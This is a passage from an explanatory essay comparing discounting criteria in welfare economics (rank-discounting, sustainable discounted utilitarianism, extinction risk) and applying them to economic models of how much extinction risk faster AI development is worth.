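The mixed criterion does not treat generations equally either. It ranks (5, 1, 6, 6, ...) above (1, 5, 6, 6, ...), so the ranking is higher when the poorest generation lives later. Readers might still prefer it to SDU if they want every gain to count and worry mainly about extreme deprivation, whenever it occurs. They have less reason to choose it if they worry mainly about a rich society depleting what its successors will need.

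### Discounting by rank

Rank-discounted utilitarianism is the closest rival to SDU, because it gives the same protection against a lasting decline and also treats generations equally. If u₍₁₎ is the utility of the worst-off generation, u₍₂₎ that of the next worst-off and so on, a stream has the value

W = (1 − δ)(u₍₁₎ + δu₍₂₎ + δ²u₍₃₎ + ...)

This works only for streams that we can sort. In (5, 4, 3, 3, ...), infinitely many generations have 3, so a list that starts with the worst off would never reach the 4 or the 5. More generally, we can sort a stream only if each generation has finitely many poorer generations after it.

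Zuber and Asheim's extended version handles the remaining cases with a limiting level, ℓ. This is the lowest level to which utility keeps returning, or comes ever closer, however far ahead we look. Generations below ℓ count according to their rank, and any utility above ℓ gets no weight:

W = ℓ + (1 − δ)[(u₍₁₎ − ℓ) + δ(u₍₂₎ − ℓ) + ...]

where the bracket includes only generations below ℓ. For (5, 1, 6, 6, ...), ℓ is 6, the worst-off generation lowers the value by 0.4 × 5 and the next by 0.24 × 1, and the result is 3.76. For (5, 4, 3, 3, ...), ℓ is 3 and nobody is below it, so the value is 3.

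If utility alternates between 6 and 2 forever, ℓ and the value of the stream are both 2. Raising every 6 to 100 would not change that value, although infinitely many generations would gain. SDU has the same fault, since it also gives the stream a value of 2 before and after the increase.

Zuber and Asheim show that a ranking is a form of extended rank-discounted utilitarianism exactly when it satisfies a certain set of axioms. They keep the ordering, continuity, monotonicity and dominance conditions that SDU also meets. Koopmans derived DU using conditions under which generations with the same utility in two streams do not affect how the streams compare, and Zuber and Asheim apply these conditions only to non-decreasing streams. They also add Strong Anonymity, which requires any rearrangement of generations to leave a stream equally good, even if infinitely many of them change places.

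Rank-discounting escapes Basu and Mitra's impossibility theorem by satisfying Strong Pareto only on streams that we can sort. On other streams it can violate even Weak Pareto, and any rule with Strong Anonymity must do the same. Zuber and Asheim show this with two streams:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | ... |
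| Second stream | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 | ... |

Every generation is worse off in the second stream, but both streams contain the same numbers. Each low value has moved two places earlier, each high value two places later, and the 1/3 into the gap. Strong Anonymity therefore makes the streams equally good. Such cases require infinitely many generations on both sides of the exchange, so they are a weaker objection to rank-discounting than a case where a harmless drug counts for nothing. Rank-discounting also allows that case because, like SDU, it gives no value to a gain for the present in (10, 4, 4, ...).

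Rank-discounting's equal treatment of generations removes one of the main egalitarian objections to SDU. SDU ranks (4, 2, 10, 10, ...) above (3, 3, 10, 10, ...), but rank-discounting values these streams at 5.36 and 5.52 respectively, so it ranks the stream with the transfer to the poorer generation higher.

Rank-discounting also gives a different result from SDU in the earlier example with a one-time investment opportunity. The optimal consumption stream is (7.1, 7.1, 18, 18, ...) under rank-discounting, compared with (8, 6, 18, 18, ...) under SDU. If the present generation consumed more than 7.1 at the next generation's expense, it would be the richer of the two and get the smaller weight, so its gain would not make up for the next generation's loss.

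### Discounting as aversion to inequality

Under DU, a lower discount factor means less concern for people who live later, whereas under rank-discounting it means less concern for people who are better off, whenever they live. Zuber and Asheim therefore claim that discounting under their criterion expresses only aversion to inequality.

A comparison of how readily two versions of the rule accept a reduction in inequality supports the claim. If the utility function has the standard form with a constant η, one version is at least as averse to inequality as another exactly when its δ is no higher and its η is no lower. A lower δ and a higher η therefore both express greater aversion to inequality. Under DU the two parameters have different meanings, and someone who cares about equality may want a low ρ to treat generations alike but a high η to favor the poor.

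Under rank-discounting, a transfer to a poorer generation can raise social welfare even without diminishing marginal utility. At δ = 0.6, an extra unit of consumption could be worth up to two thirds more to a rich generation than to a poor one, and a one-for-one transfer from rich to poor would still not lower social welfare.

The effect on policy depends on whether later generations are richer or poorer. For two generations below the limiting level, the consumption discount rate is approximately

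r = ρ × (difference in rank ÷ difference in time) + ηg

If consumption always rises, rank and date coincide and this is the Ramsey rule. If consumption falls, the difference in rank is negative, so the contribution of ρ is also negative.

Suppose consumption falls by 1 per cent a year for a century, then jumps to a lasting level above where it started. Treating each year as a generation, the discount rates during the century of decline are as follows, with the rates for steady growth of 2 per cent for comparison:

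| Parameters | Growth of 2%, both rules | Decline of 1%, DU | Decline of 1%, rank-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus: ρ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 5.5% | −0.5% | −3.5% |
| *Stern Review*: ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 2.1% | −0.9% | −1.1% |

Nordhaus's parameters support slower action on climate change than Stern's if future generations are richer, but under rank-discounting they support stronger action if future generations are poorer. Zuber and Asheim prove the general result that greater aversion to inequality raises the discount rate for benefits to richer generations and lowers it for benefits to poorer ones.

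The best argument for rank-discounting over SDU is that an opponent of discounting can accept the reduced weight on rich descendants without agreeing that a person's date of birth matters. The argument is less helpful for deciding how large δ should be, since it replaces a dispute about the value of later people with one about how much inequality is acceptable.

### The loss of consistency over time

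Equal treatment has a drawback that SDU avoids when the future is known. A generation's weight depends on how many others are poorer, including generations that have already died, so leaving the past out of the calculation can change the ranking of the remaining options.

In the investment example, the present generation uses rank-discounting and plans for the next to consume 7.1. When the next generation takes over, it is the poorest of those that remain, so it has a weight of 0.4 and all later generations together have 0.6. It would choose to consume only 6.4, so that later generations could have 19.3 instead of 18. This would leave it worse off than the generation before it, which the original plan was meant to avoid. The no-decline rule has the same problem unless each generation treats its predecessor's consumption as a minimum.

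A society could keep to the original plan by continuing to count past generations, but it would need to know how well off they were. The problem does not arise in Ramsey's economy or the resource model, since later generations would choose the same path. Someone who needs a rule for a sequence of separate decisions may still prefer SDU, which always gives later generations reason to continue with the plan when there is no risk. This advantage matters less for a single irreversible choice, and equal treatment is then a good reason to use rank-discounting.

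### When the number of people can change

Rank-discounting over infinitely many generations says nothing about how many people should exist. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, extend it to finite populations of any size by ranking individual people. They set utility at 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and add a critical level c, which is at least 0. On the scale used so far, a population of n people has the value

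W = (1 − δ)[(u₍₁₎ − c) + δ(u₍₂₎ − c) + ... + δⁿ⁻¹(u₍ₙ₎ − c)]

The formula is a response to two well-known problems. Adding up utilities leads to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion that, for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. Subtracting a positive critical level c from each person's utility avoids this, but lives with utility between 0 and c then count as negative. This leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Very Sadistic Conclusion that, for any population with terrible lives, a large enough population with lives between 0 and c is worse.

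Both conclusions require that adding people at the same level can change the total without limit. Under rank-discounting, the weights never add up to more than 1. With δ = 0.6 and c = 0, ten people at 100 have a value of 99.4, and no number of people at 1 can have a value above 1. With c = 5, any number of people at 1 has a value above −4, while a single person at −100 has a value of −42.

Rank-discounting avoids both conclusions and always counts an additional bad life as a loss. Asheim and Zuber show that no number-dampened form of utilitarianism, a broad family that includes total and average utilitarianism, does all three.

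The drawback is that adding a good life can make things worse, even when it harms nobody. A new person at a low rank moves everyone richer to a later rank, which reduces their weights. If ten people have 10 each, adding an eleventh with anything below 9.94 lowers the value, even though c is 0. If δ is 0.99 instead, the threshold is only about 0.96, but it rises towards 10 as the population grows.

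As an uncomfortable consequence, the rule can rank adding one life not worth living above adding two lives worth living. Adding one person at −1 to the ten people at 10 reduces the value from 9.94 to 5.56, while adding two people at 1 reduces it to 4.22. Asheim and Zuber show, however, that if the utility function has an upper limit, some lives are bad enough that adding enough of them is worse than adding any number of good lives. This rules out the most extreme versions of the problem, but not the example here.

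They also prove in later work that this kind of loss is unavoidable for anyone who accepts a few other conditions. No consistent ranking can always count an extra good life as an improvement and also rank transfers from rich to poor as improvements, place any population of good lives above any population without them, and limit the effect of numbers as rank-discounting does. A reader who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion and cares about inequality may therefore accept the loss, while one who thinks that creating a happy person is never bad would need another rule.

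Ranking people instead of generations also makes δ much harder to choose. With δ = 0.6, the ten poorest people in the world would have over 99 per cent of the weight. If δ were instead close enough to 1 to give the poorest tenth of 8 billion people half the weight, doubling the population without changing the distribution of utility would raise the poorest tenth's share to three quarters. Asheim and Zuber show that when any two populations are repeatedly copied, the comparison between them approaches a leximin comparison. The rule's aversion to inequality therefore depends on the number of people as well as on δ and the utility function, which weakens the claim that δ measures it.

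SDU has no comparable difficulty with large numbers because it compares present welfare with future welfare instead of ranking people. But Dietz and Asheim's population-adjusted version, which is close to average utilitarianism, doesn't resolve questions about creating people either.

### Ranking people who may never exist

*Evaluating intergenerational risks* (Asheim and Zuber, 2016) extends the rule again, to uncertain futures. It describes each possible person by a level of wellbeing and a probability of existing. A future person who could have either a good or a bad life counts as two possible people, each with some probability of existing. Dietz and Asheim used the same view of identity to defend ex post evaluation.

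The rule lines up all possible people from worst off to best off and gives each a stretch of the line as long as their probability of existing. Someone who is certain to exist occupies a full unit, and someone with an even chance occupies half a unit. Weight falls continuously along the line, so that a point at distance s from the start has weight δˢ. This gives the formula

W = ∫ δˢ (u(s) − c) ds

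where u(s) is the utility of whoever occupies position s, and the integral runs from 0 to the expected number of people.

For example, suppose one person lives now with a utility of 5, and one person will live later with either 10 or 2, with equal probability. At δ = 0.6 the weights are:

| Possible person | Utility | Position on the line | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later, bad outcome | 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 35.2% |
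| Present | 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 48.4% |
| Later, good outcome | 10 | 1.5 to 2 | 16.4% |

The weighted average is 4.76. A safe policy that gives the later person 5.2 for certain has a weighted average of 5.08, so the rule ranks it higher, as ex post SDU did in a similar example with infinitely many generations. The expected number of people is two under both policies, so the critical level does not affect the comparison.

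Under the main axiom behind this extension, a policy is better if, after people are lined up in this way, utility is at least as high at every position and higher at some. The axiom also implies that splitting one possible person into two, each with the same utility and half the probability, makes no difference. If the probabilities add up to 1, so that the expected number of people is one, the formula becomes a form of rank-dependent expected utility. John Quiggin introduced that theory in 1982 to describe decisions in which people give bad outcomes more or less weight than their probabilities alone would justify.

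Some implications are harder to accept. If everyone has the same wellbeing, only the expected number of people matters. The rule therefore ranks a population of ten billion that lasts 100 years equally with a population of one billion that lasts 1,000 years. It also ranks a population of known size equally with a gamble that has the same expected size. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that people may have reasons to prefer more contemporaries or more descendants.

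Consistency over time is also harder to maintain under risk. The weight of a person in one possible future depends on how well off people would have been in others, so planners would have to remember possibilities that never came about. Asheim and Zuber suggest either accepting this or having planners predict how later decision-makers will depart from the plan and choose the best policy given those departures. The ex post version of SDU is also inconsistent over time, so this problem is not a strong reason to return to SDU.

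## How extinction enters the calculation

One version of rank-discounting gives each possible person a probability of existing, but SDU has no such version. When Asheim and Mitra proposed SDU, they set aside the probability that the world will end. Dietz and Asheim point out that critics who make the usual complaint about DU, that it treats later generations unfairly, also assume that every generation will exist. In Dietz and Asheim's climate simulations, humanity survives in every draw.

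SDU compares each generation's utility with future welfare, but nothing follows the last generation before extinction. Applying SDU to extinction therefore requires a decision about how to treat the missing generations. Zero coding gives each of them a utility of 0. Truncation ends the stream with the last generation and spreads the weights over the people who do exist. Zero coding can be calculated with Asheim and Mitra's formula, and truncation with Dietz and Asheim's population-weighted formula, though neither paper considers this case.

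### Zero coding and truncation

Suppose every generation has a utility of 5 until humanity dies out. With δ = 0.6 the values are:

| Generations before extinction | DU, zero coding | SDU, zero coding | DU, truncation | SDU, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.97 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No extinction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under zero coding, the last generation has welfare 5 and future welfare is 0. The last generation is better off than the future, so SDU gives it no weight, and the stream from that point has value 0. The same comparison applies to each earlier generation, so the whole stream has value 0. DU gives each existing generation its usual weight, so the value is 5 × (1 − 0.6ᵀ) for T generations.

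Under truncation, the last generation has all the remaining weight because nobody comes after it, so the value from that point is 5. Each earlier step averages 5 with 5, so the value stays at 5.

SDU therefore gives no value to postponing a certain extinction in this example, whichever coding we use. DU gives some value to postponing it under zero coding, though most of that comes from the first few generations. Going from three generations to ten adds 1.05, and going from ten to infinitely many adds only 0.03.

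The two codings err in opposite directions. With zero coding, a million generations at 100 followed by extinction have an SDU value of 0, while an endless future at 0.1 has a value of 0.1, so SDU ranks the endless future higher. Anyone who thinks a very long and happy history is worth something even if it ends has to reject this ranking.

With truncation, survival can lower the value. If the present generation has 5 and is the last, the value is 5. If humanity instead continues forever at 4.9, the value is 4.9, so SDU ranks immediate extinction higher. Adding one more generation to a lone generation at 5 raises the value to 5.375 if the new generation has 6, and lowers it to 4 if it has 4. Postponing extinction raises the value only if the extra people are richer than those who came before them.

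This second problem comes from dividing by the discounted number of people, and DU has the same problem when it includes that division. Without the division, DU's total for generations at 5 would rise from 5 for one generation towards 12.5 for an endless series. Dietz and Asheim could divide safely because policy does not affect population in their formula. SDU cannot drop the division, because future welfare must be comparable with one person's utility.

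### Why non-existence is not zero consumption

Extinction means that there is no one to be well or badly off, so it differs from a fall in consumption to zero. An economic model already has a utility for each level of consumption, but its utility for zero consumption applies to someone with nothing to live on.

The difference also matters for the arithmetic. Dietz and Asheim define utility only for positive consumption, and their climate study uses the form −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption c approaches zero. If we treated extinction as zero consumption, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would make a policy's expected value minus infinity, and all policies with any risk of extinction would be equally bad.

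Giving extinction a utility of 0 is no better with this function. Under −1/c, utility is negative at every level of consumption and approaches 0 as consumption grows without limit, so extinction would rank above any possible life. With logarithmic utility, whether a life ranks above non-existence depends on the currency unit. A person who consumes $500 a year has a utility of 6.2 if we count in dollars, which is above non-existence, but −0.7 if we count in thousands of dollars, which is below it.

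If every generation exists, adding 10 to each generation's utility raises the SDU value of every stream by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. When extinction is possible, the same addition can change the ranking, because what a generation's existence adds to the value depends on the gap between its utility and the level for non-existence.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, avoid this confusion with zero consumption by treating non-existence as a separate outcome in a person's utility function. They set its utility to zero and measure the utility of actual lives from there. Someone still has to judge how good a life must be to score above zero, because consumption data cannot settle this.

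Suppose again that living generations have 5. Different levels for non-existence give these SDU values:

| Level for non-existence | Extinction after 3 generations | Extinction after 10 generations | No extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −10 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.22 | 5.01 | 5 |

Lowering the level assigned to missing generations makes extinction worse, but it never makes a later extinction better than an earlier one. If the level is at or below 5, the value equals that level for every extinction date. If it is above 5, the missing generations count as better off than the living ones, and SDU ranks an earlier extinction higher. The indifference to dates therefore arises because SDU gives no weight to a generation that is better off than its future, not because the level was set at zero.

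### When extinction is a risk

Comparing policies that lead to different probabilities of survival is more useful than comparing policies under which extinction is certain but happens at different dates. The order of averaging also matters in this comparison.

Dietz and Asheim prove that the ex post value, which evaluates each history and then averages, is never higher than the ex ante value, which averages first. It is strictly lower whenever the present could turn out either better or worse off than the future.

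A risk of extinction easily creates this situation in a growing economy. Suppose the present generation has 2 and all later generations will have 10, unless humanity dies out before the next generation. With zero coding and δ = 0.6:

| Risk of extinction | DU | SDU, ex ante | SDU, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.80 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| 20% | 5.60 | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| 90% | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

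At an extinction risk of 20 per cent, the later generations have an expected utility of 8, which is higher than the present generation's 2, so ex ante SDU agrees with DU. Ex post SDU assigns 6.8 to the history in which humanity survives and 0 to the one in which it goes extinct. Its expected value is 0.16 lower than DU's because DU also counts the present generation's utility in the extinction history. At a risk of 90 per cent, the later generations' expected utility is 1, which is below the present generation's 2, so ex ante SDU also gives the present no weight.

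The last column follows a simple formula. If no life is worse than non-existence, every history that ends in extinction has a value of 0 under zero coding. If utility never declines in the histories without extinction, SDU and DU agree about those. Ex post SDU therefore equals

(probability of surviving forever) × (DU value of the survivors' stream)

with an average over the surviving histories if there is more than one.

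This formula gives distant risks much more weight than DU does. Suppose every generation has 5, and there is a single 10 per cent risk of extinction. SDU gives 4.5 whether the risk comes before the next generation or ten generations from now. DU gives 4.70 in the first case and 4.997 in the second, so the later risk hardly matters under DU. Ignoring the date is defensible if extinction is worse the more future it destroys and the future is endless, since extinction at either date would destroy infinitely many generations.

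The same formula cannot distinguish between policies if the risk of extinction persists. Suppose that the chance of extinction before each new generation never drops below 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving n generations is then at most 0.999ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Humanity is therefore certain to die out eventually, so ex post SDU gives every policy a value of 0.

Ex ante SDU gives the same result if utility has an upper limit. The expected utility of generation n is at most 0.999ⁿ times that limit, so it also approaches zero as n grows, and the value of a stream cannot exceed future welfare at any later date. A policy that keeps the risk at 0.1 per cent and makes everyone rich is therefore exactly as good as one that raises the risk to 50 per cent and makes everyone poor. Without an upper limit, the ex ante result could differ. If survivors' utility grew by 2 per cent per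 generation and the risk stayed at 1 per cent, expected utility would rise forever, although the ex post value would still be 0.

It is not even enough for the risk to fall towards zero, because it has to fall fast enough. In each of these cases, everyone who exists has 5:

| Risk before each new generation | Chance of surviving 1,000 generations | Chance of surviving forever | DU | SDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
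| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... | 81% | 81% | 4.59 | 4.06 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... | 47% | 0 | 4.56 | 0 |
| 0.1% every time | 37% | 0 | 4.99 | 0 |

In the first row, the risk halves with each generation, and the risks add up to 20 per cent. In the second, the risk is 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation, and the risks add up to infinity. The first four risks are almost the same in both rows, yet SDU gives 4.06 in the first row and 0 in the second. Ex ante and ex post SDU agree here because expected utility falls from one generation to the next. The difference between the rows depends on risks hundreds of generations from now, which nobody can estimate.

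On the best available physics, eventual extinction is the realistic case, and in that case SDU gives every policy a score of 0. Chichilnisky and colleagues treat extinction as inevitable because the sun will slowly make the Earth uninhabitable. They add that human ingenuity is unlikely to entirely remove the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. SDU's sensitivity to a permanent loss, however distant, is one of its attractions when the loss is avoidable, but when the loss is certain, it prevents SDU from ranking policies by what happens beforehand.

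An analyst could avoid the problem by choosing a horizon and assuming that anyone alive at that date has descendants forever, much as Dietz and Asheim fix consumption after 2395. But the choice of horizon can determine the ranking. Suppose one policy gives everyone 5 with an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and another gives everyone 6 with a risk of 0.2 per cent. The second ranks higher only if the horizon is less than about 180 years away. With a distant enough horizon, the policy with the lower yearly risk always ranks higher, however poor it leaves people.

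### Survival risk as a reason to discount

DU can handle the same risks without coding each history separately, because a chance of extinction works like a discount rate. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the date of a person's life cannot affect the value of their happiness. His one qualification, which Chichilnisky and colleagues quote, was that the effects of our actions on later people, and even the existence of those people, are more uncertain.

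Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the discount rate from this uncertainty. Let M be the chance of extinction in each period, and set population to zero once extinction occurs. People in period t enjoy their utility only if humanity has survived t periods, which has a probability of (1 − M)ᵗ. If population is otherwise constant, the expected total is

u₀ + (1 − M)u₁ + (1 − M)²u₂ + ...

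This is DU's sum with a discount factor of 1 − M, although every person who comes into existence counts equally. An individual's risk of death does not add to the discount rate here, because births replace those who die. A purely selfish individual would discount at roughly the sum of that risk and the risk of extinction.

Chichilnisky and colleagues justify the same sum with a version of the original position. They imagine a benefactor who could turn out to be any person in any generation, with the same chance of being each person if that person's generation comes into existence. Later people have less weight in the total only because they are less likely to exist.

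Chichilnisky and colleagues' method requires utility to be bounded above and below and the expected number of people to be finite. The second requirement is hard to meet if population grows. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, the expected number can become infinite when population grows by 1 per cent a year and the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent. Chichilnisky and colleagues also assume that human action has a negligible effect on the background risk. This assumption fits asteroids and supervolcanoes better than climate change, which they say could hasten extinction if people manage it badly enough.

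The *Stern Review* discounted utility at 0.1 per cent a year on these grounds. If that rate is the annual risk of extinction, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century. At Dietz and Asheim's main rate of 2 per cent, the chance would be only 14 per cent. A discount factor of 0.6 per generation would mean a 40 per cent risk of extinction in each generation and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten more generations. Extinction risk can justify a low rate, but on its own it cannot plausibly justify the rates that economists commonly use for investment.

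Growiec and Prettner conclude from their formula that people who recognize a higher risk of extinction should discount the future more, which reduces what they are willing to invest in preventing extinction. If the risk is 1 per cent per generation, humanity can expect about 100 more generations, so a measure that removes one percentage point of risk before the next generation saves about one generation in expectation. If the later risk is 10 per cent per generation, the same measure saves only a tenth of a generation. DU gives prevention some value in both cases, whereas SDU with zero coding gives it none because the risk persists.

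Fleurbaey and Zuber observe that economists use the utility discount rate to represent either uncertainty about whether future generations will exist or a pure preference for the present. SDU has a single factor, δ, for both. When the present is better off, SDU therefore leaves out both the chance that future generations will not exist and any preference for the present.

If δ = 0.6 is entirely a survival probability, the later levels in the earlier choice between (10, 4, 4, ...) and (8, 4.5, 4.5, ...) are what people will have if they exist. The present generation certainly exists, and the expected number of later generations is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ... = 1.5. Giving up 2 units now raises the level of each later generation that exists by 0.5, so the expected total gain is 0.75. SDU still ranks the sacrifice higher, at 4.5 against 4, because it compares the levels as if the later generations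 were certain to exist.

That weakens the utilitarian argument for Hammond Equity for the Future (HEF). In this example, it takes at least four later generations to make up for the loss, and the expected number here is less than two. At the *Stern Review*'s rate, with thirty years to a generation, the expected number is about 33. Most moderate sacrifices would then pass the utilitarian test, except those that bring very small gains to each later generation.

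A defender of SDU could separate discounting for the risk of extinction from discounting that limits what a poor generation owes to richer ones. Let s be the chance that the next generation exists, and β the discount factor for the second reason. When the present is worse off than the future, the overall discount factor would be βs. When the present is better off, it would be s instead of 1, so the present would have a weight of 1 − s. At the *Stern Review*'s rate that weight is about 3 per cent, so a sacrifice by a better-off generation would need to raise the utility of every later generation by at least about 3 per cent of the utility given up.

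This is a small change in most practical cases, but it violates HEF, which sets no minimum gain. It also corrects only the weights. Since the weights still add up to 1, a stream with utility 5 for everyone who exists has a value of 5 whatever s is, so lowering the risk of extinction adds no value. To make survival count, the analyst has to include the histories in which humanity dies out and decide what utility to assign to non-existence.

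## Ranking faster AI development under these criteria

Faster AI development could make later generations much richer, but it could also cause human extinction. Economists have modelled this tradeoff with sums of utility, usually discounted, and do not appear to have used SDU. The SDU results here come from applying the published formulas to those models and to made-up utility streams.

### How long to use a dangerous technology

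Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk of extinction M. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone then has the same consumption forever. With the utility of death set at 0, the expected value of using AI for T years is proportional to

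e^(−MT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is the survivors' utility. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as g/M, the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk, is greater than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this value at about 6 for an average American today, since a year of life is typically valued at $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate. He tries extinction risks of 1 and 2 per cent a year, and says he made these two numbers up.

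At a risk of 1 per cent, g/M is 10, so society should use AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption. How long this takes depends on η, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls and is also the usual measure of risk aversion. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the value of a year of life rises one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for that value to rise from 6 to 10. If η is 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57 per cent.

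| η | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 0.98 |

At a risk of 2 per cent, g/M is 5, which is below 6. The best choice is therefore not to use AI at all, whichever value of η is right.

The results depend so heavily on η because utility has an upper limit when η is above 1. In another version of the model, society can accept a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. The highest risk worth taking is 35 per cent when η is just above 1, 4.9 per cent when it is 2 and 1.9 per cent when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent when η is 2 and 2.6 per cent when it is 3.

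Jones also points out that poor people have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In a society with half of average American consumption and an η of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. Even at a risk of 2 per cent a year, this society should therefore use AI for more than five years and accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

### Where SDU agrees with this model

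In Jones's simplest model, every possible history is constant. Either everyone has the survivors' utility forever, or nobody exists from the start. With zero coding, ex post SDU equals the probability of surviving forever times the DU value of the survivors' stream, which here is Jones's expression. Rank-discounted utilitarianism and the mixed criterion also give the same answer, because no generation in a constant stream is worse off than another.

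The criteria no longer agree if a generation lives before the outcome. Suppose one generation has today's consumption, and the growth and the extinction risk arrive before the next generation. With logarithmic utility, DU still recommends 40 years of AI, because the first generation's utility is the same whatever happens later. Under ex post SDU, the first generation's utility has no value in a history that ends in extinction, so a higher extinction risk reduces the value of that generation's life as well as the lives of its successors.

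SDU then recommends starting to use AI only if g/M is greater than 6/δ. With δ = 0.6, this threshold is exactly 10, so the recommended use falls from 40 years to none. With δ = 0.9, SDU recommends 33 years of use when η is 1 and 3.6 years when η is 2.

This extra caution is hard to defend, because the first generation lives equally well whether or not humanity later dies out.

In Jones's model, if AI also halves the death rate, the highest one-time risk worth taking rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent when η is 2. But the model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality means more people are alive at any time, which raises total utility. Dietz and Asheim's version of SDU divides by the discounted number of people, which reduces the acceptable risk to about 5.4 per cent.

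SDU gives a very different answer if a generation's utility means wellbeing over a whole life. Living for 200 years instead of 100 could then double each later generation's utility, which would be worth a risk of up to 50 per cent if the risk and the benefit were both immediate. Counting whole lives seems closer to the purpose of a rule for generations.

### Whether slower development is safer

Jones assumes that the world is safe if nobody uses AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this assumption makes stopping look better than it is, because dangerous technologies already exist. Their models add up the extinction risk at every future moment. If the total is X, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), the same probability that appears in the formula for ex post SDU.

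The effect of speed on X depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from living with a technology, such as a stock of nuclear weapons, moving quickly to a safer level of technology lowers X by shortening the dangerous period. If the danger comes from developing something new, such as an AI with unknown effects, going faster means taking the same risks sooner, so X stays the same unless haste makes each step more dangerous.

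For example, suppose that progress through a dangerous stage takes 200 years, with a total risk of 0.4, and that society could do it in 50 years instead:

| Source of the danger | Chance of survival, 200 years | Chance of survival, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the technology | 67% | 90% |
| Developing the technology | 67% | 67% |
| Developing it, with the danger of each step proportional to speed | 67% | 20% |

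Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes societies safer by making them richer. Richer people give up less wellbeing when they spend money on safety, and they have more to lose. Risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution do. In their December 2025 abstract, they add that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

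This argument assumes that safety policy responds to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it does not. The risk at each moment is the level of technology times a safety factor, which falls on a fixed schedule, in proportion to the inverse square of time. If technology grows roughly with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, extinction is certain. In the earlier 2024 version of their paper, they limit their main claim to an acceleration that affects all sectors alike. That claim does not cover a policy that speeds up AI without speeding up protection against it.

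A permanent background risk can make SDU favor extreme gambles. Suppose that everyone has a utility of 5 and that a society stops technological progress when its risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year. The society will last 1,000 years on average, but with zero coding its SDU value is 0, as it is under any constant risk of extinction. SDU therefore ranks stopping progress below a project with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone at once and a 1 per cent chance of making humanity safe forever, which has a value of 0.05. With thirty years to a generation, DU values stopping progress at about 4.8 and the project at 0.05. Few people who want to protect later generations would accept SDU's ranking.

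AI could also create an extinction risk that keeps growing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world in which faster growth raises the danger and nobody acts to reduce it. The average time until extinction is √(π/(2εg)), where g is the growth rate with AI and ε is the strength of the link between consumption and risk. This corresponds to an annual risk that rises by εg each year. If εg is 0.0001, the risk reaches 1 per cent a year after a century, and humanity lasts about 125 years on average. Growth four times as fast would halve that average.

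Under these conditions, a planner with η above 1 would almost never choose AI, however fast the growth. With η at or below 1, the planner would accept more risk in exchange for faster growth. SDU again gives the AI path a value of 0 for any η, as long as lives are worth living.

SDU does better with what Growiec and Prettner call the paradox of doom, that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to reduce it. Suppose that the present generation has 2 and that every later generation will have 5 if it exists. The present generation could accept 1.4 instead, and so cut the risk of extinction before the next generation from 20 to 10 per cent. One generation later there is another risk, which nobody can change:

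| Later risk | DU, no sacrifice | DU, sacrifice | SDU, no sacrifice | SDU, sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 3.26 | 3.04 | 3.20 |
| 50% | 2.48 | 2.45 | 1.52 | 1.60 |

Under DU, the later risk makes the sacrifice no longer worthwhile, because the present generation loses just as much but the expected benefit is smaller. Ex post SDU multiplies both the loss and the benefit by the chance of surviving the later risk, so the sacrifice is worthwhile with or without that risk. Under SDU, someone who worries that AI will remain dangerous for a long time therefore still has a reason to reduce the danger now, provided that permanent survival is possible.

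### A gamble on faster development

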